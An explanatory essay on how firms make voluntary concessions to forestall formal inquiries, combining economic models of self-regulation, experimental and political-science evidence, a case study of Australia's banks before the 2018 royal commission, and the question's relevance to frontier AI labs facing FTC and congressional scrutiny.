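# Voluntary concessions made to head off formal inquiries, and the case of AI labs

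## What does it mean to head off an inquiry with a concession?

When a public body threatens to investigate an industry, firms often announce their own reforms and argue that the investigation is no longer needed. Australia's banks did this before the federal royal commission into their conduct. The question of whether such reforms make an investigation unnecessary also arises in the history of tobacco, chemicals and social media, and since 2023 it has arisen for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

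A concession is a change in conduct, disclosure or oversight that a firm makes without a legal duty to do so. In these cases, the firm hopes to avoid a formal inquiry, which is an examination by a public body that can usually compel documents or testimony. Lawyers call the authority to demand such things, with penalties for refusal, compulsory powers, and an investigator without them has to rely on voluntary cooperation.

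Acting first to make an inquiry or a rule less likely is a kind of preemption. (American lawyers also use that word for federal law displacing state law.) Some preemptive concessions are good reforms and others are nearly worthless, and it can be hard to tell which when they are announced.

### Four elements

A case counts as heading off an inquiry with a concession when it has four elements. Someone makes a credible call for an inquiry. The firm makes a concession that outsiders can see. The concession comes after the call or in anticipation of it. And the firm, or someone speaking for it, claims or implies that the inquiry is now unnecessary.

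An invented example contains all four elements. A company called Larkfield runs forty nursing homes, and a newspaper reports a series of deaths from falls in them. The chair of a legislative health committee, who can issue subpoenas, says she wants Larkfield's staffing rosters and incident logs. Nine days later, Larkfield announces higher minimum staffing and hires a retired judge to review its safety record. Its chief executive tells reporters that families need more nurses on the wards, not two years of hearings.

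Changing a single fact can mean that Larkfield is no longer heading off an inquiry with a concession. If only a newspaper columnist calls for an inquiry and no official takes up the idea, Larkfield is responding to bad press, as companies routinely do. If it denies the story, hires lobbyists and changes nothing, it is fighting the inquiry without conceding anything. If the board approved and published the staffing plan a year before the newspaper's story, the timing is a coincidence. And if the chief executive announces the same staffing rise and the same judge, but also sends the committee the rosters and offers to testify, Larkfield is cooperating, even though the residents get the same extra nurses.

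The definition doesn't require a particular motive, because outsiders can rarely see it. It doesn't require success either, since the committee may go ahead with its inquiry anyway. A case still counts if the reform is a good one. Larkfield's nurses, for example, may well prevent falls, whatever the chief executive had in mind.

Two of the elements are hard to judge. The first is whether a call for an inquiry is credible, which depends on who makes it. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats who wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath. Members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing or issue a subpoena, so that choice lay with Speaker Mike Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Such a letter is a credible threat only to the extent that it might persuade someone with that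 power to act, or that its signatories might soon hold the power themselves.

Counting anticipated inquiries is more troublesome, because every firm in a controversial industry can expect an inquiry eventually. A loose reading would include nearly every reform such a firm ever made. A sensible reading requires evidence that the firm expected a particular inquiry, such as a draft resolution or an internal memo. Likewise, an implied claim should rest on someone's actual words or acts, for instance a friendly legislator citing the staffing plan while voting against hearings.

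### What an inquiry brings out

A rule governs what a firm does next, while an inquiry establishes what the firm has already done and what its staff knew at the time. Much of that evidence exists only in the firm's own files. A legislature could, for example, pass a minimum-staffing law for nursing homes without reading any of Larkfield's incident logs.

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the US Supreme Court gave the standard argument for compelling disclosure: "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for Congress, quotes the passage in its manual on oversight. A company's announcement of its own reforms is volunteered information, even if the company is honest. Committees get most of what they want by asking, as the manual also makes clear, but much of that cooperation depends on the threat of compulsion.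 During an investigation of the White House Travel Office, Congress received contested documents on the day set for a floor vote on holding the White House counsel in contempt.

Two examples show how hard it is for the public to get such facts. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to report on chatbots that act as companions. It wanted to know how they tested for harm to children before and after release, how they made money from users' engagement, and how they enforced their own age restrictions. Nobody could learn most of this by using the chatbots. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, can go deeper. Under its governing statute, as published on govinfo, it may require a manufacturer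 to hand over recorders, whatever it needs to read them, and enough design data to run its own physics-based simulations instead of relying on the manufacturer's.

The public does not always learn what investigators find. In a memo on its powers, the FTC (2025) says its investigations before a complaint are generally non-public, though it may publish parts of what it collects when that serves the public interest. In January 2025 it published a staff report on partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers. Congressional committees need a majority vote to release confidential material from a closed session. The NTSB is more open because the public can request its records by statute, except for trade secrets and other protected material (govinfo).

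A firm may therefore fear the investigators less than the plaintiffs' lawyers who will read the published record. In transport, Congress has partly addressed that fear by barring the use of certain NTSB products in civil lawsuits. The NTSB's *Office of the General Counsel* (2025) lists enforcing the bar among that office's duties.

### Who can compel what

A royal commission is an inquiry that a government sets up to investigate one subject, with a fixed brief and a report at the end. Australia's federal royal commissions operate under the *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel compilation, 2026). The other three bodies below are American and permanent. Their powers come from the statutes, rules and cases set out in the Congressional Research Service's manual, the FTC's memo and the NTSB's governing law.

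| Body | Who opens the inquiry | What it can demand | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal commission (Australia, federal) | The Governor-General, by letters patent | Sworn testimony, documents, written statements | Up to two years in prison |
| US congressional committee | The committee or its chair, within its jurisdiction | Sworn testimony, documents, and in many committees depositions | Up to one year in prison and a fine, or a court order to comply |
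| FTC, under section 6(b) of its Act | The commissioners | Written reports and answers to specific questions | A daily penalty, after a notice of default and 30 days' grace |
| NTSB (aviation) | Nobody: the duty is automatic | Testimony, documents, recorders, design data | A court order, then contempt of court |

A concession can head off an inquiry only if the investigator can choose not to investigate. The NTSB has no such choice in aviation, because the statute, again on govinfo, provides that the board "shall investigate" each accident involving civil aircraft. By contrast, most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the senior member of the minority party. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair do so without that member's consent, so a company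 facing any other Senate committee has a second person to persuade.

Once an inquiry formally demands information, a concession has very little legal weight. A witness before an Australian royal commission may refuse only with an excuse that a court would accept as reasonable, and a promise to do better doesn't qualify. American agencies can demand information without suspecting wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's demand for special reports and held that law-enforcing agencies may satisfy themselves that a corporation's behaviour is consistent with the law and the public interest, so they don't have to accept the company's own assurance.

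So the argument that reform has made an inquiry unnecessary has to succeed before the inquiry opens or while someone is still drafting its scope. The scope matters because a few words in the founding resolution can put records out of the inquiry's reach. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court read a House committee's authority over "lobbying activities" to cover only approaches made directly to Congress, so the contempt conviction of a witness who had tried to influence public opinion did not stand.

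A slow inquiry also gives a company time to change its product many times and then call the findings out of date. When the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to nine social media and video companies in 2020, Bloomberg Law noted scepticism about such studies because they can take years to complete (*FTC's Demand for Tech Company Data Shows 'Underutilized' Power*, 2020).

### Heading off disclosure, heading off rules

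Larkfield might fear a staffing law, which would permanently raise its wage bill. Or it might fear that the committee will read its incident logs, which might show that managers knew about the falls and did nothing.

These fears call for different concessions. If Larkfield fears the law, the obvious concession is a substitute, such as an industry code with a staffing ratio somewhat below the one the legislature had in mind. If it fears having to disclose the logs, it needs to satisfy public anger without handing them over. An apology, compensation for the families, or a review by someone the company chooses would help. Larkfield could even support the staffing law.

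That last possibility matters because people tend to treat a firm's request for regulation as proof of good faith. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, comes close to this when she argues that industries do not typically lobby for their own regulation, and that once AI developers warn of catastrophic harm, the debate over whether government needs to act should be over. She may well be right about the need for rules. But her proposed commission would examine the federal government's role, the responsibilities of developers and deployers, the sharing of information with regulators, and international alliances. None of these topics concerns what a particular company knew about a particular incident, so an AI developer could sincerely welcome the commission and still dread a subpoena for its internal messages.

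South Australia's royal commission on AI is similar. The South Australian Government (2026) appointed its three commissioners on 1 October and expects a final report in mid-2027. In an earlier announcement, *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence*, the government said the commission would propose policy "rather than look retrospectively" at issues from a judicial or legal angle. A company with embarrassing files therefore has less to fear from this commission than from a single subpoena by a hostile committee chair. According to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026), the government has also said that it will not delay any state AI regulation or policy because of the commission, which guards against the inquiry being used to put off rules.

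The two threats are connected, because a firm that keeps its records closed may also escape a new rule without having to argue against it. Before the FTC can begin writing a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, it must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", and the evidence may well be in company files. A congressional subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, so what a committee learns is supposed to inform legislation. Avoiding a rule, however, does not keep the records closed. An industry code may persuade legislators to drop a bill, but a later investigator could still seek the old documents.

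### The forms a concession takes

The most common concession is probably the company's own review. The company picks the reviewer, writes the brief and usually decides how much of the result to publish. Larkfield's judge may be honest and still have no power to make a manager answer a question.

An industry code is a form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. It covers only future conduct. Many codes consist of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a firm to make and that usually carry no set penalty for breach.

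An industry can also head off an inquiry by funding a research body, though this works more slowly and subtly. It shifts the question from what the companies know to what scientists know, which can stay unsettled for decades. The body may still produce good research, particularly if its scientists control the agenda and can publish without permission.

A product change can help immediately. If Larkfield fits better bed rails, fewer people fall that night. But the change doesn't explain why the old rails stayed in use for so long, and inquiries are often held to answer that kind of question.

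Supervised access for outsiders is the concession closest to an inquiry. The firm lets selected people see its systems or records on terms it has agreed to. The value of this access depends on what the outsiders may ask for, what they may publish, and whether the firm can dismiss them. Baird wants the government to require embedded independent reviewers at AI companies. If it did, the access would no longer be a concession, because the companies would be legally required to give it.

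### Why the question arises for AI labs

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their own staff hold most of the evidence about how a model behaved in testing or how a security incident unfolded, and public bodies have started to ask for it. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The next day, CBS News reported an FTC investigation in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). By mid-October, the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

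AI has no counterpart to the NTSB's automatic duty to investigate. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill that would set up a standing body for AI and cybersecurity. For now, an inquiry into an AI lab begins only when a chair, commissioner or minister decides to open one, and the lab can try to persuade that person not to.

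## Why would a firm give ground before it is forced to, and does it work?

A firm that volunteers a reform spends money that no law requires it to spend. The usual explanation is that a good reputation wins customers and staff. But Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, notes some evidence that consumers look at the price and don't care much about corporate responsibility. The economist Vincenzo Denicolò proposed a more devious motive, which Dana and Nadler (2019) mention in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. A firm may adopt a costly standard to provoke a law that imposes the same cost on its rivals.

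Either motive may lie behind a particular reform, but a firm that hopes to head off an inquiry makes a different calculation. It gives something up now to avoid losing more later. Economists have worked out, mostly for pollution laws, when this benefits the firm. Their reasoning also helps explain why the public can lose more when a firm heads off an inquiry than when it heads off a rule.

### The smallest offer that works

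Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that political action takes money and effort. People who live near a polluting factory may all want a stricter law, but to get one they have to find one another, raise money, hire experts and keep up the pressure for years. If the factory cleans up somewhat on its own, they would gain less from a law, and at some point the campaign is no longer worthwhile.

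The three economists treat this as a version of a familiar business problem, in which an established company tries to keep a newcomer out of its market. In the standard models, the company does this by ensuring that the newcomer would lose money. A polluter can instead keep citizens out of politics by making them better off.

For example, suppose each unit of clean-up is worth 1 to the neighbours, and a law would force the factory to clean up 10 units. A campaign for the law would certainly succeed but would cost the neighbours 3, leaving them with 10 − 3 = 7. If the factory volunteers 7 units, they gain nothing by campaigning. An offer of 6 would fail, because they could gain 1 by campaigning, and an offer of 8 would be one unit more than necessary. In general, if each unit is worth v, the law would bring R units and organising costs k, the smallest offer that works is R − k/v units.

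The neighbours get 7 whether they fight or not. The factory saves 3 units of clean-up, plus whatever it would have spent opposing the law. Nobody is worse off or wastes money on a campaign. This is a fairly good argument for letting firms preempt rules, and the best there is.

The factory has to offer more when the threat is more serious. If the neighbours already have an organisation and a campaign would cost them only 1 unit, the factory must offer 9. If a campaign would cost 10 or more, it doesn't need to offer anything. If the campaign costs 3 but has only an even chance of producing the law, the neighbours expect 5 units from it before costs, so an offer of 2 is enough.

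Maxwell and colleagues also looked for this pattern in data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. That fits the model, since people who already belong to a group are easier to organise. But a region with more conservationists probably also has more customers and employees who dislike pollution, and they may have influenced firms too. The finding also indicates only that firms give ground under threat, not that giving ground makes the threat go away.

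### If the public underestimates the harm

In the example so far, the neighbours know what clean-up is worth to them. In practice they often don't, because the evidence about the harm is in the factory's files. The rest of the example extends the model and is not a result from Maxwell and colleagues.

Suppose each unit of clean-up is worth 1 to the neighbours, but they believe it is worth only 0.5. They value the 10 units the law would require at 5, and expect to be left with 2 after campaign costs of 3. The factory can match that by offering 4 units, which they also value at 2. They accept, believing they have lost nothing, but the 4 units are actually worth 4, and a successful campaign would have left them with 7 after costs.

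The more the neighbours underestimate the value of clean-up, the less the factory has to offer, because the cost of organising a campaign then seems equal to more units of clean-up. If a campaign costs 3 and they think each unit is worth 0.5, they will give up 6 units to avoid organising one.

| What the neighbours believe a unit is worth | Smallest offer that keeps them at home | True loss compared with campaigning |
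|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 7 units | 0 |
| 0.75 | 6 units | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 units | 3 |
| 0.3 | nothing | 7 |

If the neighbours overestimate the harm, the factory has to offer more than 7, so it has good reason to correct them by publishing its records. It will tend to keep quiet when their error saves it money.

### Why it is worse to lose an inquiry than a rule

When the neighbours know the truth, they lose nothing if the factory heads off a law, since they get 7 either way. An inquiry is different because it can change what they believe. If investigators read the factory's files and report that a unit is really worth 1, an offer of 4 is no longer enough and the factory has to offer 7. By heading off the inquiry, the factory keeps the difference of 3.

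The firm may keep that difference more than once. People who drop their demand for an inquiry go into the next dispute with the same low estimate of the harm, so the next concession can be just as small. Dropping a campaign for a law doesn't deprive people of information in this way, and they can resume it the next year. Other people could also have used the inquiry's findings. If ten towns have factories of the same type, and all of them believe the figure of 0.5, one inquiry could be worth 30 to them together, but the residents of a single town have little reason to pay for it on behalf of the other nine.

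A firm also cannot make up for a lost inquiry by offering more. Seven units of voluntary clean-up can replace ten compulsory ones, but the families at Larkfield, the imaginary nursing-home company, would not learn whether its managers had ignored earlier falls, however many extra nurses it hired.

This argument is weaker if the public realises how little it knows. Suppose the neighbours think a unit is equally likely to be worth 1 or nothing, which again averages 0.5. An inquiry would reveal which is true. If a unit turned out to be worth 1, they could hold out for 7. If it turned out to be worth nothing, they could decide not to campaign and save the cost. On average, they expect 3.5 from an inquiry, compared with 2 from campaigning without knowing the value.

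If the neighbours could get an inquiry for free, the factory would have to offer them 7 units to give it up, because 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. It would make the same offer to neighbours who knew the truth. If the inquiry cost them 1, an offer of 5 would be enough. If it cost 1.5 or more, the offer would fall back to 4. People who can easily get an inquiry therefore get a better offer even when no inquiry takes place.

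They may also learn something from the offer itself. A factory whose pollution did no harm could open its files and offer nothing, so a generous offer from a factory that insists on keeping its files shut suggests its pollution did harm. This isn't conclusive, because firms also keep records private because they want to protect trade secrets or fear lawsuits.

Not every inquiry is worth having. Some cost a great deal and find little, and some confirm what everyone already knew. The loss from heading off an inquiry is largest when the firm knows much more than the public and the public is confidently wrong.

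### Delay

The example treats the dispute as a single bargain, but real disputes go on for years. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models the contest over time between a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator who may or may not be active. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

The public can easily lose more from a delay than it saves. Suppose the law would bring 10 units every year, and the regulator waits three years to see whether the factory's 7 units are enough. The public loses 3 units a year, or 9 in all. If the regulator then decides that 7 isn't enough, the neighbours still have to pay for their campaign.

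Egorov and Harstad also find that the effect of activism depends on the regulator. Without an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps the activists and hurts the firms. With an active regulator, they do so to preempt public regulation. Boycotts and self-regulation then hurt the activists and help the firms, presumably because the activists would otherwise have got something better from the regulator. A voluntary reform may therefore be a gain in a country where the government was never going to act, but a loss where it was about to.

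Delay probably helps a firm more when it faces an inquiry than when it faces a rule. A pollution limit will be about as useful in three years as it is now, but an investigator who arrives three years late may find that key employees have left and nobody remembers the meetings.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The example also makes the strong assumption that the factory keeps its word. Glachant (2004) points out in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* that almost no voluntary environmental agreements are legally binding. If a firm breaks one, the regulator's only remedy is to ask the legislature for the law that the agreement was supposed to replace.

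Glachant's model has three players: a regulator who wants the best result for the public, a polluter that wants to keep its costs down, and a legislator who writes the law if the other two fail to agree. The legislator cares partly about public welfare and partly about campaign contributions, so the polluter can pay to weaken the law. Without that risk, the regulator could count on an ideal law and would have no reason to accept a voluntary promise.

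Suppose that cleaning up B units costs the polluter B²/20, and that each unit is worth 1 to the public. The ideal amount is 10 units, since beyond that point another unit costs more than it is worth. If the legislator gives equal weight to welfare and contributions, the polluter's lobbying lowers the legal requirement to 5 units. The polluter then spends 1.25 on cleanup and another 1.25 on contributions, for a total of 2.5. For the same 2.5, it could clean up about 7 units voluntarily.

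If promises were binding, both sides could gain from an agreement somewhere between 5 and 7 units, which is still short of the ideal 10. Glachant proves that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when enforcement is perfect, because the polluter can spend on clean-up what it saves on lobbying.

When promises aren't binding, the outcome depends on how much the polluter cares about the future. Breaking its promise would cost it 2.5, but only later. If the polluter values future costs at 80% of present ones, that penalty is equivalent to 2.0 today, and it will keep any promise up to about 6.3 units, which is better for the public than the law. If it values future costs at only 20%, the penalty is equivalent to 0.5 today, and it will keep promises only up to about 3.2 units. The public would then do better with the law, even though the law is weak.

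With these cost assumptions, the outcome of Glachant's equations depends on d, the weight that the polluter gives to future costs, and w, the weight that the legislator gives to public welfare, each between 0 and 1. The law will require 10w units, and the polluter will keep a promise of up to 10√(wd) units. The promise can therefore beat the law only if d is greater than w, meaning that the polluter gives more weight to future costs than the legislator gives to public welfare.

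The impatient polluter, however, will sign any agreement in Glachant's model, because signing delays the law. Suppose the regulator asks for 6 units. Keeping that promise would cost the polluter 1.8, and breaking it would cost only 0.5 in today's terms, so the polluter will sign and then break the promise, which Glachant calls a "delaying" strategy. A regulator therefore can't tell from a signature whether the firm will comply.

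The regulator in the model knows this but cannot tell which type of polluter she faces. She can set a target low enough that even the least patient firm would meet it, or she can ask for more and accept that some firms will cheat. The better choice depends on how uncertain she is.

Lobbying also affects how a voluntary promise compares with a law. If lobbyists can easily sway the legislator, the law will be weak, which makes a promise look better. But that weak law is also the only punishment for breaking the promise. Glachant finds that promises do the most good, relative to legislation, when lobbyists have some control over the legislator but not complete control. The published version of the paper, *Non-binding voluntary agreements* (2007), therefore advises governments to use such agreements selectively, considering the industry and how much lobbying influences Congress.

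The same reasoning applies to a concession that heads off an inquiry. If Larkfield promises more nurses and then quietly cuts the rosters, the penalty is that the committee holds its hearings after all. That may not worry Larkfield much, because by then the deaths are old news and the chair may have lost her seat. A committee that wanted Larkfield to keep its word would have to maintain the threat of hearings, for example by fixing a date on which it will check the rosters and decide again.

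### How people respond to voluntary programmes

In these models, people know exactly what a concession is worth to them, or at least behave as if they do. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how real people respond. They ran experiments on six environmental issues with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom may press for environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists.

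The participants first gave their opinion of a strict measure, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary programme by the companies and gave their opinion of the strict measure again. In the plastics case, a deep programme meant packaging with 70% recycled content, and a shallow one meant 30%. In a broad programme every company took part, and in a narrow one only half did.

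Modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. The researchers simulated what this might mean politically, as Malhotra describes in a summary of the work. When companies did nothing, supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases. This fell to 16% when all the companies joined a shallow programme and to 4% when they all joined a deep one. Deep programmes with few members made only a slight difference.

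So a shallow programme gave the industry about four fifths of the protection of a deep one, provided everyone joined. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective, and suggests that outside auditors check what companies do and tell the public what they find.

This is hard to reconcile with the simple model. Suppose that all the companies are the same size and that those outside the programme use no recycled plastic. Then a narrow, deep programme brings the average recycled content to 35%, and a broad, shallow one to 30%. People who cared only about the amount of recycled plastic should slightly prefer the narrow programme. Yet it was the broad one that reduced their support for regulation. Malhotra guesses that a programme covering every company looks like a true substitute for a law, since a law would also cover every company.

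It is less clear how many companies have to join. In a 2017 working paper, the researchers found the effect only when nearly all companies joined, but in the published article they say, more cautiously, that it was strongest when all of them did. Malhotra's summary compares programmes that include half the companies with programmes that include all of them, so it doesn't show what would happen if a single large company stayed out.

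The industry needs broad membership, but every company benefits if the threat of a law goes away, including any that did nothing to remove it, so each would prefer that the others make the concessions. Glachant mentions this free riding but leaves it out of the model. A trade association can help by requiring its members to join a programme, as the chemical industry did with Responsible Care. Setting the standard low enough for the least willing company to accept can also help. If the experiments are right, the industry loses rather little political protection by doing so.

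Experiments like these probably exaggerate the effect. The participants read a description of a programme and answered straight away, whereas in a real dispute they would also hear campaigners say that 30% isn't much. People who answer the same question twice, with new information in between, may also feel that the researchers expect them to change their minds. But that expectation is less able to explain the finding that breadth matters more than depth, since it would have been the same for both kinds of programme.

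### When a concession raises demand for a law

When a company changes its ways voluntarily, people might see that it is dealing with a problem and lose interest in a law. But the company is also tacitly admitting that the problem exists, and its announcement might bring the problem to people's attention and convince them that it needs regulation. Dana and Nadler set out to test which effect is stronger.

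In two studies, the researchers looked at support for laws requiring practices that companies had already adopted, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They found that a corporate announcement can increase support for legislation, although the effect varies with people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators cite corporate endorsements when explaining a policy to the public.

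The two teams asked about different laws, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Malhotra and colleagues. In the plastics experiment, the law was a ban on packaging and the companies' programme was a much milder promise about recycled content. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what some companies were already doing. It's quite possible that a supermarket's switch to cage-free eggs makes people keener on a law requiring them and less keen on a ban on egg farming, because the switch shows that the milder law is practical and makes the harsher one seem unnecessary.

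If that is right, a concession tends to pull the law towards what the firm has already done. That may suit the firm, since such a law costs it little and binds its competitors. But regulators may also demand more from a firm that has shown it can do more, according to research by Lyon and Maxwell that Dana and Nadler cite.

All of these experiments are about rules. They don't show whether a concession also reduces support for an inquiry, and there are reasons to think that it might not. When Larkfield hires a retired judge to review its safety record, some people will be reassured, but others may suspect that there is something wrong for the judge to find. A new reform can also draw attention to how long the firm went without it.

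### When politicians open inquiries

Public opinion matters to Larkfield mainly because it may influence the committee chair. She decides whether to hold hearings, and she has interests of her own.

*Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), by the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, examines how British governments decide whether to set up an inquiry. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a minister "may" set one up when events have caused public concern or could do so, which leaves the decision to the minister.

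Sulitzeanu-Kenan compared issues from 1984 to 2003 that had led to an inquiry with a random sample of issues that had not, drawn from a list of 620. Epidemiologists use the same method to study rare diseases. For each issue, Sulitzeanu-Kenan measured how much national newspapers covered it and how popular the government was at the time. Coders also recorded who was blamed, and counted blame on companies, private individuals or local authorities as "remote".

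The results show that ministers' decisions about whether to hold an inquiry were strongly influenced by the wish to avoid blame in the short term, media attention, and the government's popularity. The merits of an inquiry, such as how much it would uncover, may also have mattered.

A minister may open an inquiry, or refuse one, to avoid blame. A minister who appoints an inquiry appears to be doing something, and can decline to answer questions until it reports. Sulitzeanu-Kenan designed an experiment to test the suspicion that appointing an inquiry helps the politician who does so (*If They Get It Right*, 2006). Some scholars also argue that an official inquiry can block other investigations, such as those by parliamentary committees or the police. But an independent inquiry may find the government at fault. The review chapter *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* says that inquiries "create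 risks to potentially implicated players", who can include the minister.

A firm's concession could affect this calculation in several ways, most obviously through the news. If Larkfield's announcement satisfies reporters, they cover the issue less and politicians face less pressure. The announcement also lets a reluctant politician say that the company has acted and that she will be watching closely.

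A concession's effect on blame is harder to predict. Suppose Larkfield accepts full responsibility for the deaths. That may calm the public, but it also makes an investigation safer for the government, because the company has already taken the blame. If Larkfield instead says that state inspectors approved its rosters every year, an inquiry becomes dangerous for the officials who would have to order it. A company might therefore protect itself better by reminding the government of the state's role than by conceding anything.

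The British evidence doesn't show how often this happens. The study grouped companies with local authorities, so it doesn't isolate corporate scandals, and it excluded commissions that only advise on policy. It also covers ministers, who have to worry about blame for their own departments, whereas an American committee chair whose party doesn't hold the White House may welcome a finding that federal inspectors were at fault.

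Glachant's problem of enforcement may also matter less to politicians, because they are concerned with the short term. In that model, the regulator wants the best result for the public, so she dislikes a promise that the firm will break in two years. A minister who faces an election in one year may not mind. The firm gets its delay, the minister gets through the election, and if the firm then breaks its promise, someone else may have to decide whether to open an inquiry.

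## What did Australia's banks offer before the royal commission, and what did it find?

Australia's banks offered reforms in 2016 and faced a royal commission in 2018, so we can compare what they conceded with what investigators later found in the banks' files. This comparison is impossible when a concession heads off the inquiry.

Storm Financial, an advice firm, had encouraged almost nine in ten of its clients to borrow against their homes and invest in shares. Those who borrowed lost about $830 million in the financial crisis of 2008 (all sums are in Australian dollars). The Commonwealth Bank (CBA), which had lent money to some of them, agreed to provide up to $268 million in compensation. In 2010 a whistleblower went to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. He alleged that advisers at a CBA subsidiary were putting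 clients into unsuitable high-risk products and forging signatures.

Kenneth Hayne, the judge who led the Financial Services Royal Commission, reviews these cases in its *Final Report* (2019). In his account, they set a pattern in which banks paid compensation on terms negotiated with ASIC and changed little about how they did business. CBA first compensated the clients of two advisers, then had to start a second programme when it became clear that the misconduct went further.

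In April 2015, ASIC announced that it was investigating firms that charged clients for financial advice but never provided it, a practice that became known as "fees for no service". The banks therefore knew about the investigation a year before they announced their reforms.

### The plan of April 2016

On 8 April 2016, the opposition Labor Party promised a royal commission into the banks if it won the coming election. The promise was credible because Labor might be in government within months. That afternoon, Andrew Thorburn, the head of National Australia Bank (NAB), issued a statement saying that a commission would be "a serious distraction", but that the bank would cooperate fully if a government decided to hold one. The statement is in emails that Treasury (2019) released under freedom of information law.

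Malcolm Turnbull's conservative government opposed a commission. As an alternative, it promised ASIC more powers and an extra $121 million over four years, a day or two before the banks announced their plan. It also required the heads of the major banks to answer questions from a parliamentary committee regularly, according to Treasury's *Turnbull Government Action in Banking and Financial Services*. The first of these annual hearings took place in October 2016.

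The banks' plan came on 21 April, thirteen days after Labor's promise. In the Australian Bankers' Association's *Banks act to strengthen community trust* (2016), the industry committed itself to six measures:

1. An independent review of sales commissions.
2. A customer advocate in every bank to help with complaints, and an evaluation of a last-resort compensation scheme for victims of bad advice.
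3. Common standards for protecting whistleblowers.
4. A register of staff who had broken the law or codes of conduct, so that they couldn't simply move to another bank.
5. An early review of the industry's code of practice.
6. Support for ASIC, including a levy on the industry to fund it.

On the same day, CBA's chief executive, Ian Narev, told a business audience in Melbourne that a royal commission was "bad policy" and would achieve nothing that strong regulators couldn't. In the speech, which is included in the documents Treasury released, he said that no discussion in nine years of executive and board meetings had given him any reason to worry about scrutiny. In August, the industry linked its reforms to the inquiry more directly. The package covered many of the issues "put forward as justification for a royal commission", according to the Australian Bankers' Association's *Bank CEOs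 declare commitment to strengthen industry* (2016).

Some of what the banks offered was going to happen anyway. The code was already due for review in 2017, and the government had announced the ASIC levy before the banks endorsed it. Both the government and the banks later listed what appears to be the same $121 million among their own contributions.

### Had the banks already started?

The industry has always maintained that it began work before Labor made its promise. The Australian Bankers' Association's *Banking Reform Program* report (2017) dated the first consultations with regulators, politicians and consumer groups to around the middle of 2015. Steven Münchenberg, the association's chief executive at the time of the announcement, gave a later date for the core work, saying it had begun "a couple of months ago". Banking Day's *Harried ABA addresses an age-old problem* reported that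 others in the industry said it was more like six weeks.

Even six weeks would put the start in early March, about a month before Labor's announcement, so the banks were probably right that the plan wasn't a response to it. But the threat of an inquiry was older than Labor's promise. In 2014, a Senate committee had called for an independent inquiry, possibly a royal commission, into CBA's financial planning business.

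The industry also admitted that politics affected the timing. Münchenberg told Banking Day that it was "obviously influenced by the current political environment", and the 2017 report said that public scrutiny had "galvanised" the banks. But there is some evidence of earlier concern that had little to do with politics. Narev said that CBA's board had started debating the bank's ethics about three years before his speech, and then asked an outside body, the Ethics Centre, to assess the bank's culture.

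The banks most likely drew the plan's topics from the consultations and timed its release in response to the political threat. The plan looks rather hurried. It promised several reviews whose results nobody knew yet, and the banks had not yet chosen the expert who would oversee it. Privacy law meant the staff register would need legislation, so the banks replaced it with standard questions for an applicant's former employer. The association had warned that parts of the plan might need new laws, but it could have checked whether the register did before promising it.

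### Why the banks asked for an inquiry

Labor lost the election in July 2016, and the reforms went ahead. In January 2017 the industry added three measures, covering account switching, small businesses and farmers, and customers with several debts. The consultant Phil Khoury reviewed the code of practice and made 99 recommendations, of which the banks accepted 96 at least in part. One of the rejected recommendations would have required default fees to be reasonable given a bank's costs.

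Stephen Sedgwick, a former head of the public service, reviewed bank pay and in April 2017 recommended that banks stop tying bonuses directly to sales. He also recommended that, by 2020, financial results count for no more than a third of the scorecard used to set bonuses. The banks accepted all 21 of his recommendations. In September 2017, the biggest banks also stopped charging other banks' customers to withdraw cash from their ATMs. Many people would have noticed this change, but it was unrelated to the misconduct that had led to calls for an inquiry.

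By November, the government was losing control of its own members of parliament. A senator from the National Party, the junior coalition partner, had drafted a bill to set up an inquiry, and the Greens agreed to support it, according to Fox Business' *Australia's Biggest Banks Pivot, Call for Financial Inquiry*. *This letter from the big banks helped shape the royal commission* (Long, 2019) reports that the banks changed their position once it was clear that rebel government members would vote with Labor and the minor parties.

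At 8.18 pm on 29 November, NAB's chairman, Ken Henry, emailed the Treasurer, Scott Morrison, a draft letter on behalf of the four biggest banks. The letter began "Further to our discussions". Henry sent the signed version at 7.28 the next morning, and the government announced a royal commission that day.

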